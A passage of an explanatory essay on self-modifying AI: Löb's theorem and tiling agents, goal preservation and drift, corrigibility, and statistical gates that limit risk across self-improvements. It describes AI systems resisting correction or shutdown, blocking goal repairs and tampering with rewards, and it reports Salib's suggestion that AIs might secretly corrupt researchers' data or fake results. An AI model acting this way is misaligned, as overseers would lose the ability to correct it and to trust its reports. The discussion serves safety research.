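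Letting the machine act on "T proves that this is safe" as if it were "this is safe" handles the assistant's report, but Weaver shows that it leaves other cases unsolved. The machine might prove "either this is safe, or T proves that it is safe" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that T can certify each of infinitely many cases without being able to prove the general statement. Limiting the length of the proofs doesn't remove the obstacle either, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for systems with limited time and memory.

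The obstacle is narrow, however. It doesn't prevent a system from proving what a particular piece of code does, and it doesn't apply to an outside checker with stronger axioms. Löb's theorem also doesn't rule out trust based on evidence. A mathematician may rely on Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, because people have used it for over a century without finding a contradiction. That record is a good reason to trust the axioms, though it isn't a proof within Peano arithmetic.

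### Trusting a smarter successor

The agent could avoid the problem by working out in advance everything its successor will do and checking each action. But then it would have already done the successor's thinking and would have little reason to build it. If the successor is much smarter, the agent can't work out everything it will do.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter successor whose actions one can't predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found it hard to write about characters far more intelligent than himself. We can often predict what a skilled agent will achieve without predicting how. For example, a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can be confident that the grandmaster will win.

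An agent that wants proof has to make the same kind of argument about its successor. It can't list the plans that a better planner will choose, so it has to argue from how the planner chooses them. For example, the planner might carry out a plan only after proving that the plan includes a request for permission. But the agent needs the middle step again to get from "the successor will have proved this" to "this will be true". The obstacle therefore matters most when the successor is smarter than its maker, which is the case that worries people about superintelligence.

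### Three generations with weaker and weaker axioms

A system can consistently trust a weaker set of axioms than its own. Suppose three planners, each of which builds the next, use the following axioms.

| Planner | Axioms | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₁: everything in T₂, plus "whatever T₂ proves is true" | Planners that act on proofs in T₂ |
| 2 | T₂: everything in T₃, plus "whatever T₃ proves is true" | Planners that act on proofs in T₃ |
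| 3 | T₃: Peano arithmetic | No planner that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic |

Planner 1 can approve planner 2 because it has an axiom that T₂ can be trusted. Planner 2 can approve planner 3 for the same reason. Planner 3 has no such axiom, so it can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

Each generation also loses some ability to judge patches. Suppose a patch contains a loop that calculates a Goodstein sequence, a series of whole numbers that usually grows enormously before it shrinks, and the patch is safe as long as the loop always ends. Goodstein's theorem states that the sequence reaches zero from every starting number. Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular starting number but can't prove the general theorem. Planner 2 can, because it can show that Peano arithmetic proves each case, and it accepts what Peano arithmetic proves. Planner 2 would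 therefore accept a patch that planner 3, the successor it approved, would have to reject.

The loss of mathematical strength may not matter much in practice, because designers could start with a hundred levels of trust instead of two, and few useful patches are likely to depend on anything like Goodstein's theorem. The bigger worry is how quickly the levels run out. Even a machine that never redesigns itself relies on its own later reasoning, which uses the same axioms. If it had to use up a level of trust every time it left a decision for later, a hundred levels would not last long.

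### The procrastination paradox

The other possibility is to let each version fully trust the next. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, tried an axiom by which agents trust the reasoning of future versions that use the same formal proof system. They found that the axiom, though it looks reasonable, is too powerful and lets agents justify terrible decisions. When the agents used only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the proof that they could trust their successors failed.

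The bad decisions are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an agent's only goal is that a button gets pressed at some point, and the agent may leave the job to its next version if it can prove that the button will still get pressed. The agent reasons that the next version will either press the button or leave it alone after proving that a later version will press it. Since whatever the next version proves is true, the button gets pressed in either case, and the agent can leave it alone. Every version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

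One reader of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, objected that this reasoning is invalid because each version passes the job to the next, and nothing shows that the chain ever ends. The button does get pressed if the universe is finite or if the first agent requires the chain of successors to end. With a limit of a hundred versions, for example, version 100 has no successor to leave the job to, so it presses the button, and the earlier versions were right to expect this. The objection is correct, but making the chain finite brings back the three planners' finite supply of trust.

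Researchers have also considered restricting the goal so that events in the far future count for very little. Pressing the button extremely late is then worth hardly more than never pressing it, so the agent has a reason to act soon. The restriction would rule out some goals that people may have. It implies, for instance, that a flourishing civilisation that dies out after some very long time is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

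### What the logical repairs give up

The 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes ways around the obstacle using unusual families of axioms. One is an endless sequence of theories in which theory n trusts theory n + 1, unless n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A machine can check any given n for this exception, so if ZFC is consistent, every generation can approve the next without reaching a last level. But no generation can prove that the exception never occurs, because that would prove ZFC consistent. Each generation can therefore vouch for its descendants up to any particular generation, but not for all of them at once.

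Another construction gives every generation the same axioms, which use a constant κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. If an agent learns that its successor has proved a statement about κ, it may conclude only the same statement about κ − 1. The agents can keep building copies of themselves, but each one proves only that the goal will hold for κ more steps, not that it will hold indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded these methods as only a partial answer. The methods avoid the contradiction but don't explain why a reasonable agent should trust itself in such a roundabout way.

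Weaver's repair replaces truth with the slightly weaker notion of being *assertible*, which means having a perfect rational justification. Weaver's system can infer from any statement that the statement is assertible, but it has no general axiom for the reverse inference. With that restriction, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and Löb's theorem causes no trouble. Designers could then let an agent act whenever it proves that "this patch is safe" is assertible. The agent also can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. This gives outsiders some reassurance that the agent can't express for itself.

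Ahrenbach approaches the problem from the logic of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. Four conditions together yield Löb's theorem:

- The agent can form sentences that refer to themselves.
- It knows what follows from its knowledge, in the sense that if it knows "if A, then B" and knows A, it also knows B.
- It knows every theorem of its logic.
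- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

The most common logic of knowledge, S5, meets all four conditions and also assumes that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach shows that such an agent would know every statement, including false ones. In KD45, the most common logic of belief, a self-referring agent believes a contradiction.

Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics that avoid this. Ahrenbach keeps self-reference, because people are capable of it and advanced AI would be too, and is unwilling to abandon the principle that knowledge is true. The middle two conditions are standard in such logics, so the natural one to give up is the last, that agents know what they know. Dropping it does little harm to an account of people, who often fail to notice what they know. But formal proof in a system like Peano arithmetic meets all four conditions, whatever logic someone chooses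 for the word "knows". A Löb-safe logic may describe a sensible reasoner, but it doesn't remove the obstacle for a machine that acts on formal proofs.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent could also give up certainty about its own reasoning. In 2013 AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost perfectly. If the system assigns a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between a and b.

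The word "almost" matters because of sentences such as "the probability of this sentence is below one half". If its probability were below one half, the system would be certain of that, and so of the sentence, making its probability one. If its probability were above one half, the system would be certain that the sentence is false, making its probability zero. The probability must therefore be exactly one half. The system can know that the probability is within any small distance of one half, but not that it equals one half, so it lacks exact knowledge of its own probabilities. No one could run such a system, because the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist without providing a way to calculate them.

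Logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2016, does provide an algorithm, although a hopelessly slow one. It sets the probabilities of mathematical statements like prices in a market, so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, the algorithm comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement about 90%. But this is guaranteed only eventually, with no stated time limit, so it is little help with a single modification that could go badly wrong next week. An agent that trusts its own future probabilities also doesn't automatically build trustworthy copies of itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists a later post on this problem, "Logical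 Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made its observations. Finding out when an agent would choose to keep its successor like itself is therefore harder than avoiding the obstacle, and that work was still at an early stage twelve years after the first tiling paper.

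In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed an even weaker requirement. Their self-improving program simulates its own code for at most T steps, evaluates the result and then writes a modified version. They accept that the Löbian obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, so they require only approximate trust over the same T steps. They also show that the program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine if its designers replace the ordinary evaluator and modifier with a proof checker and a proof searcher. That version has Schmidhuber's guarantee, but it also needs proofs.

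Without the proofs, the program has the weakness of any test with a time limit, and none of the theorems bounds how wrong the approximate trust could be. Zhang and colleagues also prove that some sequence of modifications can overwrite any safety rule inside the program, and conclude that firm rules must sit outside the code the program can change. Their proof relies on an evaluator that accepts every modification, so it doesn't show that a strict evaluator would allow such a sequence. But the evaluator is part of the same code, so the program could eventually rewrite it too.

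### Does the problem need its own solution?

Christiano took part in a workshop that refined the 2013 paper, but doubts that stable self-improvement needs separate work. Christiano's argument, in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, assumes an agent that shares our values and estimates things as well as people do. To decide whether to build a successor, the agent estimates how well things would go if the successor existed. Since the agent is assumed to be good at estimating things about the world, it won't predictably overestimate or underestimate the successor. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem while developing human-level AI, and that if they don't, they could leave it to a human-level AI.

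On this view, an agent should treat its own judgment like that of a wise colleague, as evidence that may be strong but that new considerations can overturn. People trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be reliable, not because of an axiom. An agent of this kind doesn't need the principle that everything it proves or believes is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from trusting itself.

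Researchers who defend the work on the obstacle doubt that ordinary judgment would be reliable enough. Their example is a human mind that runs on a computer and plans to modify itself a billion times. If it relied on ordinary reasoning, they expect it would either end up with very different values or realise that it couldn't be confident enough and stop making most of the changes. Formal proof is the only way they know to get enough confidence for most such changes.

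Christiano thinks that talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's efficiency more than thirteenfold, and by then the system would have made the earlier design work obsolete. The number of changes that matter may be in the tens, and each version could watch its successor at work before handing over to it. If so, even the finite supply of trust in the three-planner example might be enough for the redesigns themselves.

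They also disagree about whether a mistake in an AI's standards of reasoning would correct itself. If the first system wrongly rejects a valid way of reasoning, it may build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt whatever ways of reasoning lead to accurate predictions. That seems plausible for arithmetic and physics, where mistakes soon show up, but less so for a claim such as "no later version will ever stop asking for permission", which yields few predictions that can be tested before it matters.

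Christiano's argument also assumes an agent that already has the right values and sound judgment about its successors. Whether people could recognise such an agent is a large part of the control problem, and leaving that question to the agent doesn't settle it. Christiano agrees that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what framework could describe that knowledge, but regards these questions as separate from the ones the tiling research addresses. The answers matter most for a successor that is smarter than its maker, because even an excellent record on every task its maker could check may include none of the tasks that only the successor can do.

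## Would a system keep its goals while changing itself?

A system that judges its possible successors needs a standard, and the obvious one is its current goals. By that standard, a successor with different goals usually looks like a mistake. Many researchers therefore expect advanced AI systems to keep their goals while changing almost everything else. Others think no system can continue learning without its goals shifting.

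### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is to protect their goals, because a change of goals affects everything a system does afterwards. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to want to burn books. The agent would then work against its original goal, so if it could foresee this, it would have a reason to refuse the change. That reason doesn't apply to a faster algorithm, which would help the agent pursue the goals it already has.

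A system can have reason to avoid gaining a new goal even if it would keep its old one. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, his 2014 book lists it next to self-preservation among the sub-goals that would help a system achieve almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The argument covers only final goals, since a system will drop a sub-goal whenever it finds a better way to reach its final goal.

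Omohundro describes three exceptions, in which a system would change its own goals. It might have a goal about its own goals, which it satisfies by changing them. Storing its goals might take so much memory that it deletes parts it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge and reveal it to rivals to deter attacks. Outside pressure can also lead a system to change its goals. A defeated military system, for instance, might accept new goals that keep some of the old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed. People could use that kind of pressure on an AI only as long as they could credibly threaten to shut it down.

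### Three kinds of agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and finds that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. At each step in the model, an agent chooses an action and can also choose the utility function (the numerical score for outcomes) that it will use from the next step on.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, 1. Suppose careful play earns an average of 0.6 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and each later move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady score of *r* is then worth *r*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*r*, in total. The three agents compare keeping the old function with switching to the new one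 as follows.

| Agent | Which goals score the future | How it expects to play after switching | Value of keeping | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The ones it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Carefully, as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Carelessly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent switches to a utility function that gives it a perfect score, and may then care only about surviving to keep that score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to switching because it doesn't realise that a new utility function will change how it plays, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses to switch because it foresees that its future self would stop trying to win, and it judges that future by its present goals.

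Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will also choose optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as making itself run faster. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent would modify itself only for a strict gain, but the newer theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily.

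The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A realistic agent might install the patch that makes a planner ask permission less often because it didn't foresee that effect. The theorem also concerns only the agent's own utility function, so it doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the argument for goal preservation. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall half painted. But by then she no longer wants it blue, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. A critic in a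 discussion of the paper replied that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but chooses something that will prevent it.

The critic seems right about an agent that cares now about how the wall will look tomorrow, which is how the realistic agent works. But Southan and the other authors are right that having a goal doesn't by itself commit an agent to judging the future that way. Southan also accepts that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons. So whether a real system would keep its goals depends partly on how people build it.

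### Goals that change with experience

Pei Wang, who designs AI systems that learn, expects their goals to change however they are built. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he defines intelligence as adapting to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. A system that does this derives new goals from its old ones using beliefs that may be wrong. The new goals may conflict with each other and may come to outweigh the ones its designers gave it. Designers could prevent this only by controlling everything the system experiences, which Wang considers practically impossible. Making an AI safe would then be more like educating a child than designing a machine, and nobody could guarantee the result.

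Muehlhauser replied that experience would change only the system's sub-goals, and that it would still have reason to protect its final ones. That is a good answer if the system keeps the two kinds of goal separate, but people often don't. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who drives to a shop only to buy groceries may grow fond of the route after a hundred trips, and miss it after moving away. The drive started as a means and became something the person values for itself.

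Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, call this kind of change motivation drift. They distinguish it from representation drift, in which a fixed goal comes to mean something else as the system's beliefs change. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy might start out doing so in ordinary ways and later conclude that giving them heroin would work better.

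Reducing either motivation drift or representation drift tends to make the other worse. Designers could prevent motivation drift by hard-wiring the goals, but then they would have to define something like human happiness so exactly that no later discovery could distort it. Alternatively, they could let the system become attached to new things, as people do, which gives some protection against representation drift. For example, a Christian who loses faith may keep helping the poor, having come to value helping for its own sake. But the same flexibility allows motivation drift and makes the system more likely to tamper with its own rewards.

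Herd and colleagues also doubt that a system would have the resources to be a realistic agent all the time. It would have to predict the consequences of each option and score them by its present goals, even when deciding what to think about next. People often use a quicker method, choosing whatever has been rewarding in similar situations. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system uses the quick method to direct its thoughts and the slow one to approve its actions. Such a system might refuse to edit its goals deliberately, but its habits of thought might still drift.

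A system may therefore have a reason to preserve a goal without being able to do so. Omohundro's argument is strongest for deliberate changes that the system understands. Wang, like Herd and colleagues, is mostly concerned with changes that happen through learning, which a system may not notice until its standards have shifted.

### Letting goals change slowly

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel would accept some change in a system's goals and try to limit how fast they change. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he doubts that making part of a system unchangeable would work at or above human-level intelligence, because the system would find ways around that part using the rest of itself, and could bribe or persuade someone to change it. Other AIs could act as guards, but then their goals would be in question too.

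Goertzel proposes metagoals instead, which are goals about how the system manages its other goals. One kind steers the system towards a state in which its main goals stop changing. Another allows the goals to keep changing, but only gradually. A system could also combine the two, letting its goals evolve when this seems manageable and holding them steady when it is too uncertain.

The mathematics of the first kind relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Let *F* be one round of self-modification, and let *d* measure the distance between two possible states of the system. If there is a number *c* below 1 such that

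d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c · d(x, y)

for all states *x* and *y*, then repeated rounds bring the system ever closer to a single state that *F* leaves unchanged. With *c* = 0.8, for example, a system that starts 10 units from that state is at most about 1.1 units away after ten rounds. Goertzel applies a probabilistic version of this to the whole system, including its goals.

The theorem guarantees that the system settles into a final state, though not necessarily the one people wanted. That state depends on *F* and not on the system's starting state, so good initial goals would not be enough. The builders would have to choose a metagoal that leads to the state people want and show that real self-modification satisfies the inequality. Goertzel only sketches the proofs and does not expect absolute guarantees.

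A further difficulty with metagoals that allow gradual change is that, in the most flexible version, the system can also revise the metagoal and the measure of how far its goals have moved. Perrier raises the general problem that if a system can edit the tests that determine whether it is still the same system, no fixed standard remains for saying that it has kept its values. A change that is small by the latest measure might be enormous by the one people originally approved. People could keep their own copy of the original measure, but that would be the sort of outside check Goertzel hopes to do without.

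### An AI's reasons not to improve itself

Omohundro thought trying to stop such systems from improving themselves was probably hopeless. If people blocked access to a system's code, or gave it an aversion to editing that code, it could build another program to do the work. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib uses much the same theory to argue that AIs would often choose not to improve themselves. An AI that could not align its successor, meaning make it pursue the goals its maker wants, would face the same danger people face when they build AI. Salib calls this fear, but only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

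Salib first claims that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear the result. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable successor and gives it the same objective. If the objective counts only the clips that each system makes itself, the two would compete for metal. Giving both a single shared goal might not help either, because the first AI may have learned in training to value something slightly different, such as bending metal. The successor might learn to cast clips in moulds instead. The first AI couldn't copy its real goals to the successor, since neither it nor anyone else would know how to find them in its weights.

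The second claim is that most such AIs would recognise this danger before they could remove it. Salib expects AIs to become able to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and finally to align what they build, because most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Progress would then level off at roughly human ability while the AIs worked on alignment, "at least if AIs have their way".

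Third, Salib claims that AIs could cooperate to resist improvement even if each was under pressure to compete. There might be only a few of them at first. They might show each other their code, or predict each other's choices if they were copies of the same system.

Competition may give an AI a stronger reason to build a successor, even one it has reason to fear. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of achieving its goal as it is, an aligned successor would have a 90% chance, and a misaligned successor would have none. Building a successor is then worthwhile if the risk of misalignment is below about 44%. If a rival is improving, and this cuts the AI's own chance to 20% unless it builds a successor, it should accept a risk of up to about 78%. An agreement with the rival could prevent this, but showing each other their code would help only if they could understand it. Salib acknowledges in a note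 that understanding the code may be hard, and much the same difficulty makes it dangerous for an AI to build a successor.

The argument also doesn't cover reckless systems. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent doesn't foresee how a modification will change its behaviour, and their hedonistic agent doesn't try to preserve its goals. Salib also sets aside narrow tools that have no model of their own goals, but he calls it a serious danger that people could use them to improve AI. If even one capable system went ahead with self-improvement, the caution of the others might not matter much.

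People can also order the improvement, and an AI's reasons for caution make no difference if it can't refuse. Salib accepts that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves, but suggests that AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results. That might avert a disaster, but AI systems would be secretly deciding how far people could develop AI.

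Salib's argument is a good reason to doubt that every capable AI would improve itself as fast as it could. It is a weaker reason to expect that people could control the process, because an AI that held back would start improving itself once it could align a successor with its own goals. People would benefit only if they had solved alignment first, or if the AI's goals were already the right ones.

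### Stable goals and openness to correction

If the goals are wrong, a system that protects them is harder to control. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. Building an agent that starts out unsure of its goals and learns them from people doesn't necessarily solve this. If learning works by changing the agent's utility function, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns, because any later goals look worse when judged by its present ones.

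Researchers call a system corrigible if it doesn't try to stop the people responsible for it from correcting it or shutting it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible. In one example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and passes a square where it may receive a request to shut down. It can refuse the request, or take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests.

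Suppose the direct route is worth 10 points if the agent refuses requests and 6 if it accepts them, because it may then never arrive. The detour is worth 9 either way. Under the original goal, the agent does best by going directly and refusing. Hudson's method scores each route as if the agent would refuse, then adds a small bonus, say 0.1, for accepting. Going directly and accepting now scores 10.1, compared with 9.1 for taking the detour and accepting, and 10 for going directly and refusing. The agent also receives its whole score when it chooses an action, so it has no future rewards to protect by keeping its goal.

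Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the new goal works as well as the original one until a request arrives. However, blocking requests must have some downside for the agent, because the method does not discourage blocking them when there is none.

Apart from the choice to accept correction, the method leaves the system's ranking of actions unchanged, so if the original goal favoured building a helper that ignores correction, the new goal would too. Hudson therefore defines a stricter property, recursive corrigibility, and extends the method to cover it. This property requires that any agents a corrigible system has reason to create are also recursively corrigible. Applying it to a smarter successor would still require someone to tell which actions create a corrigible agent, which is close to the problem of proving a successor safe. Hudson's experiments used small grid worlds and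 prompted language models, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence that redesigns itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that self-modification could undo even a partly successful attempt to give an AI human values. An AI would use its current preferences to decide what to prefer in future. It would correct a habit of predicting badly, since accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would have no reason to remove that desire, because keeping it would lead to more of those cheesecakes.

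The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI that modifies itself could lose useful impulses. Curiosity makes people look for information without calculating what it is worth. An AI that was curious but didn't value its curiosity might replace it with that calculation, and it could lose kindness in a similar way. Small differences in what the AI thought about early on could lead to very different goals. The supplement suggests that these goals would eventually settle into a state the AI had no wish to change. On this view, the goals could drift while people were still able to correct them and become stable once people no longer could.

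The argument depends a good deal on which preferences the AI has at the start. If it valued kindness or accepting correction for their own sake, the same reflection would give it a reason to keep those values. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is unlikely to produce the right preferences by default. But if small accidents matter as much as they think, it is also hard to predict which values would survive. Builders would have to judge this before the AI began to revise itself, when they had seen little of how it reflects on its goals.

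## Do small risks add up over many modifications?

A gate that is nearly always right may still let through a disastrous change if the system modifies itself often enough. How fast the danger grows depends on how the risks of different changes are related, and on what later versions do about earlier mistakes.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each modification has a chance *p* of causing a serious failure, and the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* modifications is

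1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% after 30 changes, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. If Christiano is right that only tens of redesigns matter, the total risk stays fairly low. Over the billion modifications that worried the tiling researchers, even a *p* of one in a billion would mean the same 63% chance.

Any constant risk per change therefore leads to almost certain failure in the long run, but a shrinking risk may not. If the builders allow a 0.5% risk for the first change and halve it for each later one, the total risk stays below 1% however many changes they make. This fixed total, divided among all future changes, is called a risk budget. It works even if the failures are not independent, because the chance that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

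The halving schedule soon demands extraordinary checks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gentler one, in which change number *k* gets the total divided by *k*(*k* + 1). With a total of 1%, the two schedules allow these risks:

| Change | Halving each time | Dividing by k(k + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 10th | 1 in 102,400 | 1 in 11,000 |
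| 20th | 1 in 105 million | 1 in 42,000 |
| 1,000th | 1 in 10^303 | 1 in 100 million |

To be 95% confident from testing alone that a failure rate is below *x*, a builder needs about 3/*x* trials without a failure. The twentieth change would need over 300 million trials on the halving schedule and about 126,000 on the gentler one. On either schedule, the checks have to keep getting better, while the systems they check probably get harder to understand.

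### When failures are linked

Assuming that failures are independent is convenient but probably wrong. For a thousand changes with a 0.1% risk each, the chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if all the failures have one common cause, so that either every change fails or none does, and 100% if no two failures ever coincide. A chain of proofs from the same axioms is close to the first case.

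A common cause makes it less likely that at least one modification fails, but more likely that several fail together. If a gate passes one patch that exploits a blind spot, it will probably pass the next one that does. If a superintelligence is choosing the patches, *p* may also not stay at 0.1%.

The formula also treats failures as permanent, although later versions may repair them. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of introducing a fault into a sound system and a 10% chance of repairing a faulty one. In the long run, the system is faulty about 1% of the time (0.001/(0.001 + 0.1)). If the chance of repair falls to 0.1%, that share rises to 50%, and without repair it approaches 100%.

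A system could plausibly repair a fault that makes it worse at things it cares about, such as a bug in its arithmetic. But it would have no reason to repair faulty goals, because it would judge the repair by those same goals. A realistic agent would protect its goals, and it might also block people from repairing them. So the faults that matter most for control may last the longest.

### The martingale reply

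Tiling researchers used proofs because they wanted to keep risks from accumulating. In the 2013 discussion of their draft, one participant replied that logic is not the only way to do this, and suggested martingales. A martingale is a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Another participant worked out what the suggestion might mean. Let *X* be the quality of the system on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which there is no return. Suppose that every modification keeps the expected quality at least as high as it was:

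E[X after the change] ≥ X before the change

Since *X* is never more than 1, its expected value can't be greater than the chance that it is above 0. A system that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never reaching catastrophe, however many changes it makes. (Strictly speaking, a quantity that may rise on average is a submartingale.)

The martingale condition is demanding. If *X* is 0.99 and a change carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the change must raise *X* to about 0.991 whenever it succeeds. After ten such changes *X* is almost 1, so no gain can offset an eleventh 0.1% risk. The condition therefore limits total risk, as a risk budget does, and the risks still have to shrink.

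Critics in the discussion made much the same point. One thought the idea restated the problem without solving it. Another asked where the underlying statistical guarantees would come from, since a change of circumstances can invalidate earlier tests. The defender answered that some statistical methods don't need identical, independent trials, and that the restatement leads to a useful rule of taking a risk only if it should yield information that reduces later risks. The rule seems sensible, but nobody in the exchange offered a way to measure *X*.

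### Gates that weigh evidence

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine uses martingales for a more modest purpose. It is a gate that replaces the Gödel machine's proof that a rewrite is useful with statistical evidence that the new version scores better than the old one.

The gate measures the evidence for a change through a series of simulated bets. The betting starts with one unit of imaginary money, and each bet is that the new version will do better on a fresh test case. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the money ever grows to 200 units is at most 1 in 200. A gate that allows a 0.5% risk of wrongly accepting this change therefore accepts it only if the money reaches 200 units.

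If a chosen total risk is divided among all the changes, the chance of ever accepting one that is not an improvement stays below that total. The changes needn't be independent, but each test must be valid for whatever candidate the system picks after seeing the earlier results.

Tightening the allowance requires less extra testing here than in the search for rare failures, because this test measures average performance. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 2,900 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the success rate by ten percentage points, at an allowance of 1 in 200. At 1 in 100 million, about 6,750 are enough. But a change that improves average performance and causes a disaster once in a million uses would probably pass, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit such catastrophic losses.

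One experiment tested the gate on a numerical task, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each. A quick screening test accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5% of the runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine never did, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test that allowed a 5% chance of error for each change, with no overall budget, also made no mistakes and used slightly fewer comparisons. In another simulation, where most of the available improvements were small, the budgeted gate accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for the ordinary test.

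Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, found the same trade-off in AI agents that rewrote their own prompts, memory and workflows. A greedy gate accepted any change with a higher validation score, and 45.6% of the changes it accepted were not real improvements. Of two strict gates with an overall budget, one accepted no changes and the other accepted three across all runs.

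Their own gate, TRUST, limits the share of accepted changes that are bad, while the strict gates limit the chance of accepting even one. TRUST brought the share down to 2.8%, and its agents ended up slightly better on average than those using the greedy gate. The formal guarantee is much weaker, because at the settings they used it allows an expected 30% of accepted changes to lose ten percentage points or more. It also doesn't count smaller losses, so a series of them could add up.

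Limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad makes sense for an agent that answers quiz questions, because a bad change lowers its score by a few points and a later change may recover them. But the limit is not enough for a superintelligence if a single bad change could make it impossible to correct, since 2.8% of a thousand accepted changes is 28 bad ones.

### Can a cautious gate keep accepting improvements?

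A risk budget may eventually halt self-improvement. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that accepts or rejects changes based on measurable features on which safe and unsafe changes overlap. Such a gate can pass fewer unsafe changes only by raising its threshold, which makes it reject more safe ones too.

In one example, safe and unsafe changes both have bell-shaped distributions of scores, with averages one standard deviation apart. If the gate faces a million proposals and may wrongly pass only one unsafe change in a million, its threshold must be so high that at most 87 of a million safe changes would get through. Scrivens also proves that if the allowance shrinks fast enough, as it does on both schedules above, the expected number of accepted improvements stays finite however long the process runs. *Empirical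 Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, reports experiments in which classifier gates met both demands in none of the 18 configurations.

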